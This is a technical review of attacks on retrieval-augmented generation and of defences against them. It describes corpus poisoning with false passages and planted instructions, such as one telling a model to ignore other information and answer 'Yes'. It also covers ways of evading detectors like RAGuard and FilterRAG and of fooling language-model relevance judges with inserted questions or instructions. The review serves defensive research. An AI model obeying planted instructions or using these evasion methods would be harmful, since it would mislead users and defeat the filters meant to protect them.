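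They also attacked every question at once, so that planted documents made up 22% of the SciFact collection and 31% of NFCorpus. Documents planted for one question then appeared in the results for others. With LSA on NFCorpus, 80.5% of questions retrieved a document planted for them, but 96.6% retrieved at least one planted document.

Reranking with maximal marginal relevance, which prefers candidates that differ from those already chosen, left the hybrid's exposure to poison unchanged at 100% and 91.0%. A filter that rejected documents with too many of the question's words lowered exposure but worsened clean results.

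These attacks were deliberately crude. Sung and colleagues describe their documents as transparent, and a person reading one would notice the repeated question. Su and colleagues used fluent passages that state a false answer, and their rates were somewhat lower. When they planted five passages per question, at least one reached the top ten for 97–100% of the questions in HotpotQA and 83–99% of those in Natural Questions, depending on the retriever.

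### What the text has to share with the question

The 100% exposure rate assumes that the attacker has the user's exact question. In the partial-knowledge test by Sung and colleagues, when the attacker knew only two random words of the question, exposure was 39.5% on long SciFact questions and 50.7% on all 300. With four words, it rose to 89.5% and 94.0%.

These figures come from the hybrid retriever, whose BM25 half scores chunks on exact word matches. An embedding model might also score synonyms highly, which would help an attacker who guesses the topic but not the phrasing, or it might add little to the score for two words out of context. Sung and colleagues didn't test partial knowledge with BGE-small.

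In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues tested the other extreme, text that shares nothing with the question. They took 100 questions from each of 11 BEIR collections, which ranged from tens of thousands of documents to 8.8 million. For each question, they planted one instruction of about sixty words telling the model to ignore all other information and answer "Yes". The instruction never reached the top five on any collection.

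This result doesn't contradict the exposure figures, because the two concern different kinds of text. The instruction mentions no subject, so there is no reason to expect it to be similar to any particular question. In one of their tests, such text had a cosine similarity with the question of around −0.1. By contrast, a passage making the false claim that Tim Cook runs OpenAI has to mention OpenAI and its chief executive, which the question also mentions. That probably explains why the false passages that Zou and colleagues planted on HotpotQA filled nearly every slot without being optimized for retrieval.

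The finding from Chang and colleagues matters for prompt injection, where the attacker may want one instruction to work on every question. However, it is not evidence that the grounding gate works, because such an instruction never reaches the gate.

Chang and colleagues also put the question in front of their instruction, much as Sung and colleagues did, but this gave only modest gains, with about 20% of planted items reaching the top five on ArguAna. Sung and colleagues got nearly 100%, but they planted five documents rather than one and counted the top ten rather than the top five. The number of documents can't fully explain the gap, since a single document was enough for 100% exposure on SciFact with the hybrid retriever.

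The embedding models also differed, as did the length of the added text relative to the question. On ten of the 11 collections, the average question was between 3 and 18 words long, so a sixty-word instruction would be several times as long. When cosine similarity is the score, this is the hard case in Xian and colleagues' geometric analysis. Questions in the other collection, ArguAna, averaged 193 words, but Chang and colleagues seem to have used at most the first 20 tokens of each.

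In other tests by Chang and colleagues, repeating the question worked well. They planted single emails in the mailbox of a real Enron employee and had an AI agent search it. In four of five scenarios, an email that opened with the user's question reached the top five results every time. In the fifth, it did so 56–63% of the time. The tactic therefore works much better in some systems than in others, and nobody seems to have isolated why.

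Chang and colleagues' own method replaces the question with a few tokens tuned against the embedding model. It brought the same instruction into the top five almost every time on seven of the 11 collections, and typically more than 80% of the time on harder ones such as MS MARCO. To explain the failures, they measured the cosine similarity of the fifth-ranked clean document, the score a planted item has to beat. On NFCorpus this averaged about 0.64, and the attack never failed. On MS MARCO it averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed. A collection with many good answers to a question is therefore harder to poison, whether or not the system has a gate.

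### Retrievers, collections and the score margin

Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, are unusual in reporting the score margin itself, as defined above. They tested 432 configurations, covering every combination of two datasets, three retrievers, three retrieval depths (2, 3 and 5 chunks), three database arrangements, two chunk sizes, two chunk overlaps and two answering models. The questions were 100 pairs with similar meanings, each with one question from HotpotQA and one from MS MARCO. Each planted passage opened with a sentence containing both the question and the false answer, then continued in an encyclopedic tone.

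They then fitted a linear regression to estimate how much each choice shifts each measure. The table shows the estimated effects on exposure (here, whether poison is among the retrieved chunks) and on the score margin. The retriever rows are relative to BM25, and the dataset row is relative to HotpotQA.

| Change | Exposure | Score margin |
|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever (BGE) | −4 points | −0.402 |
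| Graph-based retriever | −17 points | −0.317 |
| MS MARCO | −10 points | −0.114 |

Pereira and colleagues conclude that poisoned text is less competitive under the dense and graph-based retrievers. The graph-based retriever follows links between related documents instead of ranking by similarity alone. Its advantage varied by dataset and was especially large on HotpotQA.

The retriever effects on the margin are hard to interpret because Pereira and colleagues don't describe putting the three retrievers' scores on a common scale. BM25 scores have no upper limit, while cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so switching from BM25 to BGE would shrink the margin even if poisoned text outscored clean text just as often. The exposure column doesn't have this problem, and it shows a gain of only four points for the dense retriever. The dataset effect is more reliable because both datasets were tested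 with the same three retrievers. It also agrees with Su and colleagues, who found that poisoned text ranked first more often on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions with every retriever they tried.

These numbers are also differences between configurations. An effect of −0.402 means that the margin was lower with BGE than with BM25, but the BGE margin may still have been positive. For a relevance threshold, the sign of the margin matters more than the difference between configurations.

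The database arrangements have a more direct bearing on gates. Adding a second, clean copy of the collection pushed the poison down by about 1.7 places. Its effect on the score margin was too small to be among the five largest, which means less than 0.025 in either direction. That is what one would expect, because a copy repeats scores that are already there and cannot raise the best clean score. Clean copies may still help, by taking places in the context that poison would otherwise fill, but they don't make it easier for a threshold to tell the two apart. (Retrieving more chunks raised exposure and made the answering models abstain less.)

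Su and colleagues found that correct passages tended to rank higher than false ones written in the same way. To test this, they planted five correct passages in place of the false ones. With DPR, a retriever trained on pairs of questions and answer passages, a correct passage ranked first for 75% of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset, while a false one did so for 54%. With a version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO, the figures were 90% and 88%. On HotpotQA, the advantage of correct passages was nine percentage points or less with every retriever. Su and colleagues suggest that correct passages look more like the retriever's training data. If so, the advantage would probably be smaller for questions about private documents or recent events, which the training data didn't cover.

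A newer or larger embedding model doesn't obviously help against this attack. Chang and colleagues tuned their text against eight embedding models, including commercial ones from OpenAI and Voyage AI and an open one with 8 billion parameters. On a collection of financial questions, the planted text reached the top five results for 90% to 100% of questions. Text tuned for one model was much less reliable on another, with success rates from 0% to 100%, so such an attacker benefits from knowing or guessing which model the system uses.

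Later attacks aim for fluent text that still ranks well. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) planted one such document per question, tuned on the retriever Contriever. The document reached the top ten for 84.6% of Natural Questions queries in a collection of 361,000 passages, and for 81.3% of MS MARCO queries in the full collection of 8.8 million. On five retrievers the attack was not tuned for, the rate was 57–73%, with the lowest rate on a commercial model from Cohere.

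Collection size had a moderate effect in Qian's tests, where the share of planted documents reaching the top ten fell from 86.4% with 100,000 passages to 74.2% with 21 million. Chang and colleagues saw no relation between size and success across their 11 collections. The two findings can both be right if success depends on how many other passages closely match the question. Qian enlarged a single collection with more Wikipedia passages, some of which would be about the same subjects as the questions. A large collection on other subjects adds few close matches for a given question.

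Qian also tested rerankers, which produce a second relevance score that a gate might use in place of the retriever's. A small reranker cut the share of poisoned documents in the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%, and one ten times larger cut it to 68.4%. When the attack took the small reranker into account, the share rose back to 79.4%. Qian didn't test this against the larger one. A second relevance model therefore scores some poisoned documents lower than the retriever does, but still ranks most of them highly.

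Fluent, on-topic poisoned passages do not always rank highly. When Qian added a sentence with the false answer to the top-ranked clean passage for a question, the result reached the top ten only 38.2% of the time. That is surprisingly low, given that the passage ranked first without the added sentence, and well below what Su and colleagues found for passages written from scratch around the question.

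### From a rank to a gate's decision

A planted document can reach the top ten without changing the answer. In one of the email tests by Chang and colleagues, the planted email reached the top five every time, but GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer in only 2% of trials when the email opened with tuned text and 14% when it opened with the question. The email carried a blatant instruction, which a model may resist more readily than a plausible false fact. Sung and colleagues did not measure answers, and they warn against treating exposure as attack success.

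Ranks partly show how well a threshold on the retriever's own score would work. If a single planted chunk is in the top five, it has outscored the fifth-best clean chunk, so any threshold low enough to keep five clean chunks also keeps the planted one. If it ranks first, the margin is positive, and any threshold that removes it also removes every clean chunk. In the tests by Su and colleagues, poison ranked first for 47–98% of questions, depending on the collection and the retriever.

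For the remaining questions, the outcome depends on the scores and the operator's threshold. Determining it would require the best clean score and the poisoned scores for every question, along with a threshold used in a real system. The published figures don't provide all of this. Su and colleagues list ten scores for one question, Xian and colleagues give average similarities for clean chunks, and Pereira and colleagues give regression effects. Chang and colleagues report average cosines of 0.70–0.89 for their planted emails, nearly all of which would pass a threshold of 0.7 if individual emails stayed close to the average. But they give no scores for the genuine emails in the same mailbox, so it is unclear how many of those would also pass.

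## Experiments that use relevance scores to detect poison

A grounding gate removes chunks with low relevance scores. A poison detector can use the same scores to remove chunks that match the question suspiciously well, since an attacker may have to exaggerate the match to get a chunk retrieved. Good results for such a detector are therefore not evidence that a gate stops poison. If anything, they suggest that it doesn't, because a chunk that scores high enough for the detector to remove will easily pass the gate's threshold.

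A direct test of a gate would plant poisoned chunks in a system with its usual relevance threshold and count how many of the retrieved ones scored below it. Sung and colleagues, and Kumar and Sahaym, together tried about a dozen filters, but none was an ordinary low-score cutoff. RAGuard and FilterRAG, two defences that look for an unusually close match with the question, also lack one. Others may have run this test, but these experiments provide only indirect evidence about low cutoffs.

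### RAGuard's upper cutoff

RAGuard, the defence proposed in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, combines an upper cutoff on relevance with a check on the writing. It first retrieves 15 passages, instead of the five an ordinary system would retrieve, to include more unpoisoned ones. It then removes any passage that fails at least one of three tests.

The relevance test compares a passage's similarity to the question with that of 1,000 texts drawn at random from the collection. The passage fails if its score is at or above the 97.5th percentile of that sample.

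The other two tests use perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model (here GPT-2, a small model from 2019). RAGuard splits the passage into two halves and gives each half $R$ the score

$$f(R)=-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_i \log p(r_i\mid r_0,\dots,r_{i-1}),$$

where $r_i$ is the *i*-th word and $|R|$ the number of words. The passage fails if the difference between its halves is in the top or bottom 2.5% of the random sample, or if the higher of its two scores is in the top 2.5%. The developers expect poisoned text to be uneven, with one half less fluent than the other. After filtering, the system passes the five highest-ranked remaining passages to the answering model.

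The developers tested RAGuard on 100 questions per dataset, with five poisoned passages for each question. The table gives the miss rate and the false-positive rate against PoisonedRAG.

| Tests used | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 30.5% / 4.7% | 79.8% / 13.5% | 50.2% / 11.7% |
| Perplexity only | 10.7% / 4.3% | 35.0% / 2.5% | 29.5% / 4.6% |
| All three | 3.8% / 2.8% | 7.6% / 3.9% | 5.9% / 9.9% |

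With all three tests, GPT-3.5 answered 97–99.9% of the questions correctly. The similarity cutoff contributed much less than the perplexity tests on every dataset. On MS-MARCO it flagged 20.2% of the poisoned passages and 13.5% of the clean ones, so it hardly distinguished the two.

In the similarity row, the upper cutoff caught 69.5% of the poisoned passages on Natural Questions, 49.8% on HotpotQA and 20.2% on MS-MARCO. An operator using the same score for an ordinary relevance gate would have to set the threshold below this cutoff, because about 95% of the clean passages scored below the cutoff. On these figures, the gate would let through at least the poisoned passages that the cutoff caught, and possibly many more.

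However, RAGuard's reported figures are inconsistent. The system removes a passage that fails any test, so adding a test can't reduce the number of clean passages removed. Yet the false-positive rate on MS-MARCO is 13.5% with the similarity test alone and 3.9% with all three tests. On Natural Questions, a version with the similarity test and the difference between halves wrongly removed 40.0% of clean passages, while the full system, which adds a third test, removed 2.8%. The detection rates are also inconsistent. On MS-MARCO, the similarity test caught 20.2% of the poison and the perplexity tests caught 65.0%, so together they could catch at most 85.2%, but the reported figure is 92.4%. The runs must have differed in some way that the paper doesn't describe.

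The percentile cutoff as described is also puzzling, because it would normally remove all 15 of the best matches for a question. Natural Questions has about 2.7 million passages, so roughly 67,000 should score above the 97.5th percentile of a random sample, and the 15 best matches would normally be among them. The developers must have computed the cutoff differently or used other scores. The results deserve little weight as estimates of how well an upper cutoff works until someone reproduces them.

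RAGuard also has a formal lower bound on answer accuracy, but the bound depends on the poisoned share of the whole collection. That share is about 0.02% in the experiment (500 of 2.7 million passages), whereas an attacker who targets a question can fill most of the top five passages retrieved for it. As printed, the bound never guarantees more than about 3% accuracy with five passages. This looks like an algebra error, since the formula multiplies by a term that the derivation divides by.

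The developers tried two attacks adapted to RAGuard, one with poison written by GPT-4 and one with poison rewritten by people. The miss rate stayed below 8% on all five datasets they used. Both attacks were meant to make the poison read more like clean text. Neither seems to have been designed to lower the poison's similarity to the question, which is how an attacker would get under an upper cutoff.

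### Counting words and comparing rankings

Sung and colleagues tested a more transparent version of the same idea. Their overlap filter computes the fraction of the question's words that a document contains, with rare words weighted more heavily, and rejects the document if the fraction reaches a cutoff. They tried six cutoffs from 0.25 to 0.95 with their hybrid retriever.

At 0.95, the filter removed every planted document that repeated the whole question, on both SciFact and NFCorpus. Sung and colleagues call this rule "attack-matched" and don't count it as evidence of a broadly effective detector. A document that repeats the question has an overlap of nearly 1 by construction, so a cutoff of 0.95 is bound to catch it. The filter did much worse when the planted documents contained only four words of the question:

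| Collection | Cutoff | Questions with four-word poison in the top ten | Clean nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.95 | 78.0% | 0.440 |
| SciFact | 0.40 | 5.3% | 0.082 |
| NFCorpus | 0.95 | 22.3% | 0.134 |
| NFCorpus | 0.40 | 0.3% | 0.065 |

Without a filter, nDCG on the clean collections was 0.465 for SciFact and 0.267 for NFCorpus, so the mildest cutoff reduced retrieval quality only slightly on SciFact but halved it on NFCorpus. The likely reason is that NFCorpus questions average only about 2.5 meaningful words, and a good document on the subject will often contain all of them. The strict cutoff of 0.40 stopped nearly all the poison but left retrieval too poor for most people to want to use.

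Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose FilterRAG, which also counts words from the answer. A small language model first answers the question from each retrieved passage separately. The filter then finds the words in the passage that are close in meaning to a word in the question or in that trial answer, and computes

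$$\text{density}=\frac{\text{number of matching words, counting repeats}}{\text{number of different words in the passage}}.$$

The filter removes passages with a density of 0.2 or more. In an invented example, it would remove a short passage with 25 different words and 10 matches (a density of 0.4) but keep a longer one with 70 different words and 8 matches (a density of 0.11).

Against PoisonedRAG, with GPT-3.5 as the answering model, FilterRAG cut the attack success rate from 82–94% to 3–9%, depending on the dataset. Accuracy was 76–88%, compared with 83–91% for a system with no poison in its collection. Accuracy depended heavily on the cutoff. On MS-MARCO with GPT-4, it was 62% at a cutoff of 0.1, 84% at 0.2, 76% at 0.3 and 46% at 0.4. At 0.1 the filter threw away too many clean passages, and at 0.4 more than half of what reached the model was poison. Edemacu and colleagues also trained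 a classifier on density and several other features. It was usually slightly more accurate, but training it requires labelled examples of poison.

For each question, Edemacu and colleagues gave the filter an artificial mix of two poisoned and two clean passages and had the system keep two. An aggressive filter looks good when half the candidates are poisoned, and the test doesn't show what harm it would do on ordinary questions with no poisoned passages. They also tested only the PoisonedRAG attack.

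Density may partly measure passage length. Kumar and Sahaym found that the PoisonedRAG passages for Natural Questions have a median of 36 words, compared with 81 for clean passages, and that about eight of the 36 come from the target question copied at the start. Eight matching words give a 36-word passage a density of at least 0.22, which is enough for removal. It isn't clear whether the passages that Edemacu and colleagues used contained the copied question. They also didn't test longer passages making the same false claim, which would have a lower density.

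Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BiRD*, use rankings instead of words. Their defence takes each retrieved document and runs a new search with that document as the query. It then compares the resulting list, the backward ranking, with the original list for the question, the forward ranking, by the standard formula for rank correlation:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_d \big(r_f(d)-r_b(d)\big)^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

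Here $r_f(d)$ and $r_b(d)$ are a document's ranks in the forward and backward lists, and $n$ is the number of documents on both. If four documents are on both lists in the same order except that the last two are swapped, ρ is 0.8. Poisoned documents tend to produce backward rankings similar to the question's, because they lie close to the question and to one another, while clean documents retrieve documents on other subjects. BiRD combines this correlation with the relevance score to decide which documents to filter out.

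Gao and colleagues report that BiRD reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate by up to 54% and raised accuracy by up to 56%, adding less than a second per question on average. The two percentages are the best results across three datasets, three retrievers and three answering models, so they don't indicate typical performance. The pattern BiRD relies on came from a pilot study with five poisoned documents per question. A single poisoned document has no other poisoned documents to retrieve, although one that closely imitates the question should still produce a similar list. A clean document that answers the question very directly might also produce a similar list, and removing that document would do the most harm.

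### The copied question

Kumar and Sahaym investigated whether such detectors recognise poison in general or only poison built the way researchers usually build it. PoisonedRAG's released code copies the target question word for word at the start of every planted passage. A detector that responds mainly to the copied question will do well in tests that use these passages but fail against an attacker who leaves the question out.

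Kumar and Sahaym used one collection each of general, medical, financial and legal text. The general collection is a sample of Natural Questions with 24,295 documents. Each collection had 100 targeted questions, 40 for training, 20 for setting cutoffs and 40 for evaluation. A small embedding model retrieved ten candidates per question, and ten defences judged the same candidates. Seven of the defences were published methods. The other three were versions of a scorer that Kumar and Sahaym trained themselves so that they could examine its parts. They don't recommend it as a defence.

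For the medical, financial and legal collections, Kumar and Sahaym generated PoisonedRAG passages from a template. For Natural Questions they had the passages that Zou and colleagues released, which let them run everything once with the question at the start of each passage and once without it, changing nothing else.

| | With the copied question | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned passages in the top ten | 99% | 93% |
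| RAGuard's AUROC | 0.953 | 0.758 |
| RAGuard's miss rate | 19.1% | 76.3% |
| RAGuard's false-positive rate | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| Miss rate if the false-positive rate is set to 5% | 21.6% | 79.6% |

About 19% of the planted passages were retrieved but missed by RAGuard with the copied question, and about 71% were without it. These figures are the share retrieved multiplied by the miss rate. RAGuard's false-positive rate hardly changed, because its cutoffs are percentiles of clean scores and the clean passages were much the same. An operator who monitored only how many clean passages the filter removed would therefore not have noticed a problem.

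For comparison, Kumar and Sahaym included a detector that does little more than search each passage for the exact question. It caught all the poison on Natural Questions with a false-positive rate of 2.5%, which is better than RAGuard on both measures. It missed 88.2% of the poison when the poisoned passages didn't contain a copy of the question. High scores on the usual version of this test, where they do contain one, are therefore weak evidence that a defence can do more than search for text.

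Kumar and Sahaym had to write their own version of RAGuard. They set its cutoffs from clean passages that the retriever returned for the 20 calibration questions rather than from random texts, which avoids the percentile problem described above. They report only the combined result of the three tests, so it is unclear how much of the decline is due to the similarity cutoff. Deleting the question probably weakens both kinds of test, since it lowers the passage's similarity to the question and removes a break in style between the opening and the rest.

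A different defence failed in a similar way. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three layers of protection on the full Natural Questions collection, the first of which filters documents as they enter the collection. According to Kumar and Sahaym, this filter failed when the researchers left the target question out of the planted documents.

In a separate test with Contriever, Kumar and Sahaym found that leaving out the copied question reduced the average number of top-five places taken by poison from 4.79 to 2.40. An upper cutoff may therefore have some value even if attackers know about it, because changing the poison to score below the cutoff also lowers its ranking. If the system also has a relevance threshold, a poisoned chunk has to score between the two cutoffs.

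Clean passages also score between the two cutoffs; otherwise the system would have no text to answer from. In the *Chicago Fire* example from Su and colleagues, an upper cutoff of 1.22 would have removed two of the four planted passages and none of the six clean ones, reducing the poisoned share from 40% to 25%. But the other two planted passages scored between 1.18 and 1.20, among the clean ones, so no pair of cutoffs could have removed them without also removing clean passages. To choose the 1.22 cutoff, an operator would also have had to know in advance that the highest score for a clean passage on this question was 1.216.

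### When the ranking survives and the cutoff fails

In the copied-question test, RAGuard got worse at ranking passages, so changing its cutoff could not have fixed the problem. It still missed 79.6% of the poison with the false-positive rate set to 5%. A detector's cutoff can also stop working even when the detector still ranks passages well.

Suppose a detector gives two poisoned passages suspicion scores of 0.97 and 0.95 and three clean passages 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, and the operator removes everything above 0.5. The miss rate is 0% and the AUROC is 1.0. The attacker then rewrites the poison so that it scores 0.30 and 0.25. Both poisoned passages still score higher than every clean one, so the AUROC is still 1.0, but neither reaches 0.5 and the miss rate is 100%. A cutoff of 0.2 would catch them again, but the operator has no reason to choose 0.2 without having seen the new attack. (The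 scores are invented.)

Kumar and Sahaym got nearly this result with their own scorer on the medical collection. The scorer caught all of the planted passages, which were much shorter than the clean documents. When Kumar and Sahaym padded the passages to normal length with randomly ordered words from clean documents, the retriever still returned 96% of the padded passages.

The scorer's AUROC fell only from 1.000 to 0.953, but its miss rate at the cutoff in use rose from 0% to 98.6%, because nearly all the poison now scored below that cutoff. A cutoff chosen to remove 5% of clean documents would have missed 32.1% of the poison, so the scores still contained much of the information needed to detect it.

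The scorer had learned to associate short documents with poison, so padding the poisoned passages helped them evade detection. When Kumar and Sahaym removed document length from the scorer's inputs and reran the experiment, the miss rate on padded poison dropped from 98.8% to 2.6%. This worked partly because the padded passages still contained the copied question. When they removed both clues, length and the copied question, the scorer's AUROC was close to 0.5, and no cutoff could have helped. But retrieval of this poison also fell sharply, to 18%, so an attacker would have gained little from it.

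They also tried to fix the problem by setting the cutoff from the scores of clean documents, which an operator could do without seeing the attack. On poison padded with ordinary medical prose, this reduced the miss rate only from 98.3% to 75.0% and raised the false-positive rate by about 1.5 points.

The collapse in this test was specific to one scorer and does not extend to every detector that uses length. Kumar and Sahaym trained a different type of model, a set of decision trees, on the same inputs, and it missed none of the padded poison. The original scorer's AUROC was 0.953, which is normally an excellent result, so a reader who saw only that figure could not have known that the scorer had become almost useless at its cutoff.

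### What the published evaluations leave open

Kumar and Sahaym also surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning to see how many could be affected. Eight verifiably used poison that contained the target question. Five others had a different giveaway, such as a passage repeated up to ten times. In one of these five, the poisoned passages were 119–162 words long and the clean ones exactly 100, so a detector that only counted words would have had an AUROC of 0.999. Two used poison built in other ways, without the question, and six didn't include enough detail to tell.

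Twelve of the 21 experiments gave no false-positive rate at the cutoff they used, and only one reported any measure of ranking. Without a false-positive rate, readers can't tell a defence that recognises poison from one that removes almost everything. Sung and colleagues tried a strict overlap filter that kept poison out of the top ten for about 95% of SciFact questions. That result alone would make the filter look excellent, but they also measured clean retrieval and found that the filter made it worse.

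Some of the studies report answer accuracy, which can partly fill this gap. The survey gives no false-positive rate for FilterRAG, but its accuracy figures show that it didn't remove most of the useful text on the targeted questions. They don't cover the far more numerous questions that nobody has attacked, where any text the filter removes is removed by mistake.

Removing the copied question is an easy check, but only three of the 21 evaluations describe such a test. All three measured attack success at a single fixed cutoff and reported no false-positive rate. The filter failed in two of them. In the third, the researchers write that they removed the question by default, but Kumar and Sahaym found nothing in the released attack code that would do so.

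Kumar and Sahaym's study, a preprint from October 2026, is small. Each result rests on 40 questions and 400 retrieved documents, and the collections are tiny compared with the millions of documents other researchers use. The main tests used only one retriever and no reranker. In a larger collection, fewer of the passages without the copied question would probably reach the top ten. The researchers re-implemented all seven published defences, and for RAGuard they had only their own version, with cutoffs based on at most 200 clean documents. They acknowledge that an error in an earlier draft made another defence appear to block most clean text. They looked for two clues in each set of poison, the copied question and unusual length, but these clues don't predict how an individual defence will behave. Predictions based on them were wrong about the direction in 40 of 90 combinations of collection,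 attack and defence.

One table in the preprint also seems to contradict the copied-question result. It covers an attack in which Kumar and Sahaym adapted passages to evade their own scorer and then tried them on the other defences. RAGuard's miss rate rose from 16.2% on the original passages to 89.7% on the adapted ones. According to the preprint, the original passages did not contain the copied question, but RAGuard missed 76.3% of such passages in the main comparison. The 16.2% is much closer to the 19.1% it missed when passages contained the question, and the 99% retrieval rate also matches that condition. The simplest explanation is a wrong label, but the drop in RAGuard's performance needs independent replication, preferably with the developers' own code.

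## Experiments on models that judge relevance, sufficiency or groundedness

The detectors tested so far use similarity scores, word counts and writing statistics. A language model can read a passage and judge its content, but whether it notices what a relevance threshold misses depends on what the operator asks it. The table lists the three usual questions and the verdict a perfect judge would return for each if the only chunk about OpenAI's leadership were the planted one naming Tim Cook.

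| Judgement | What the judge reads | Question for the judge | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The question and one chunk | Does this chunk address the question? | Relevant |
| Sufficiency | The question and the retrieved chunks | Do these chunks contain enough to answer it? | Sufficient |
| Groundedness | The retrieved chunks and the finished answer | Do these chunks support this answer? | Supported |

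The planted chunk passes the checks for relevance, sufficiency and groundedness without any error by the judge. A judge with information about who runs OpenAI might still reject the chunk, but none of the checks requires that information. Most published experiments use an easier task, in which the inserted text is nonsense or off topic and an attentive reader should mark it down. A judge that fails this task would make a poor gate, but passing it doesn't show that the judge would reject a false passage on the right subject.

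### Relevance judges and rerankers

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models from 2023 and 2024 with human judges on 129 questions and 4,222 passages from TREC, a series of search evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST. Humans and models scored each passage from 0 (unrelated to the question) to 3 (dedicated to the question, with the exact answer), and a score of 2 or more counted as relevant.

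Most of the models labelled more passages relevant than the human judges did. The judges labelled 33% of the passages relevant, while GPT-4 with the simplest prompt labelled 53% relevant and Cohere's Command-R+ 84%. GPT-4 was right about 92% of the passages it labelled non-relevant but only 56% of those it labelled relevant. This matters for a gate because it admits chunks based on the relevant label, which is the less reliable one. GPT-4o, the newest of the nine models, labelled 32% of the passages relevant and was right about 69% of those.

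Many of the wrongly accepted passages contained the question's words but did not answer it. To test whether the words themselves caused the errors, Alaofi and colleagues strung together 100 random English words for each of 53 questions and inserted the question at a random point. All of these passages should score 0, but with the simplest prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26% of them, or roughly 14, a perfect 3.

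GPT-4 was less susceptible with two longer prompts, one that asked for an explanation before the score and one that asked it to rate the page's trustworthiness as an intermediate step. When Alaofi and colleagues inserted the question into real but non-relevant passages, GPT-4 raised its score more often, though usually only to 1, so a gate requiring a 2 would still reject them. GPT-4o did well in these tests, especially on the nonsense passages.

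They also tried opening a passage with the claim that it was dedicated to the question and contained the exact answer. This worked less well than inserting the question. All the larger models except Command-R+ gave a 0 to every nonsense passage that opened this way.

GPT-4o did much worse on a different test. *Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) used the same four-point scale with two judges, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Besides adding questions to random passages, Tamber and Lin added random, unrelated sentences to passages that answered the question. The table shows how often each judge gave the altered passage a perfect score.

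| Altered passage | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random passage, question added at the start | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Relevant passage from the collection, random sentence at the start | 53.2% | 22.6% |
| Relevant 100-word passage written by GPT-4o, random sentence at the start | 98.6% | 0.4% |

Llama's 0.4% is less impressive than it looks, because the model gave a 2 to nearly all the passages in that row. GPT-4o's 98.6% may partly reflect a bias toward its own text, since it wrote the passages it judged.

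Only the scores of 3 are clear errors in these tests. The scale reserves 2 for passages whose answer may be "hidden amongst extraneous information", which fits a relevant passage with a stray sentence. But with GPT-4o as the judge, a gate that admits chunks scoring 2 or more would have admitted 97.9% of the altered passages from the collection, and the inserted sentences would have entered the prompt with them. Because a relevance score rates the passage as a whole, unrelated text can pass the gate when the rest of the passage is relevant.

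Some of the errors followed no sensible pattern. GPT-4o gave more perfect scores when the random sentence came first (53.2%) than when it came last (30.6%), and adding a second random sentence raised the figure slightly, to 55.7%. A careful reader would have objected more when the passage opened off topic, and more to two stray sentences than to one.

Another of Tamber and Lin's tests is closer to the PoisonedRAG passages that open with the target question. They took passages that GPT-4o had given a 2 and added the question at the start. GPT-4o then gave 46.0% of them a 3, although the question added no information. So GPT-4o resisted copied questions in passages on other subjects, but often not in passages already on the right subject.

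A gate can also use the score from a reranker. Tamber and Lin tested four rerankers by comparing each altered passage with the top 100 results of a BM25 search. All four were far easier to fool with question words than GPT-4o was. MonoT5-large, one of the larger rerankers, gave first place to a list of scrambled words that opened with the question for 16.7% of questions. When the question was repeated three times, the figure rose to 39.0%, compared with 32.8% for the smaller version of the same model.

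The rerankers did worst on queries phrased as claims. On SciFact, when a random passage opened with the claim being checked, MonoT5-large ranked it first 85% of the time and always in the top five. Llama 3.1 8B gave a quarter of such passages a score of 2 or 3. The copied claim may look like evidence for itself because it reads like a statement of fact.

Tamber and Lin then changed GPT-4o's prompt to require a 0 for passages containing harmful and irrelevant material, and to rule out a 3 for passages containing anything completely unrelated. On one set of questions, this cut the share of passages with random sentences scoring 3 from 42.5% to 9.8%. The share scoring at least 2 fell only from 96.6% to 89.5%, so a gate set at 2 would have blocked few more of them. For passages with hateful sentences, the share scoring at least 2 fell from 76.9% to 16.9%. GPT-4o's ordinary scores also moved further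 from the human scores, with the average error rising from 0.56 to 0.64 points.

The improvement on hateful text suggests that a judge can apply an extra criterion when the passage itself shows whether it meets that criterion. Nothing in the wording of a false statement about who runs a company shows that it is false.

### Whether newer judges do better

GPT-4o did better than GPT-4 on nonsense passages. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested two more recent open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B, in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*. They inserted either the question or an instruction into TREC passages, in eight languages including English, and measured how often the model rated a passage more relevant than human judges had.

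| Inserted text | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 26% |
| The question, across the eight languages | 25–31% | 30–38% |
| An instruction in English | 69% | 54% |
| An instruction in one of the other seven languages | 18–38% | 31–62% |

Both models were still susceptible. Inserted questions had a modest effect in every language, while an English instruction roughly tripled GPT-OSS's rate. Alaofi and colleagues found the opposite for large models in 2024, although they used different instructions and models.

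Vo and colleagues also tried PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to find and remove injected text before the judge reads the passage. It reduced the rate for English instructions to 25% for GPT-OSS and 30% for Qwen. They report that it usually failed to recognise an inserted question as an attack, and sometimes deleted legitimate text when there was nothing to remove. But the rates they give for inserted questions after filtering, 19–21% for GPT-OSS and 28–30% for Qwen, are close to the rates with nothing inserted. They call the study preliminary, and they give the rates without insertion as 19% and 23% in one place and 22% and 26% in another, so differences of a few points mean little.

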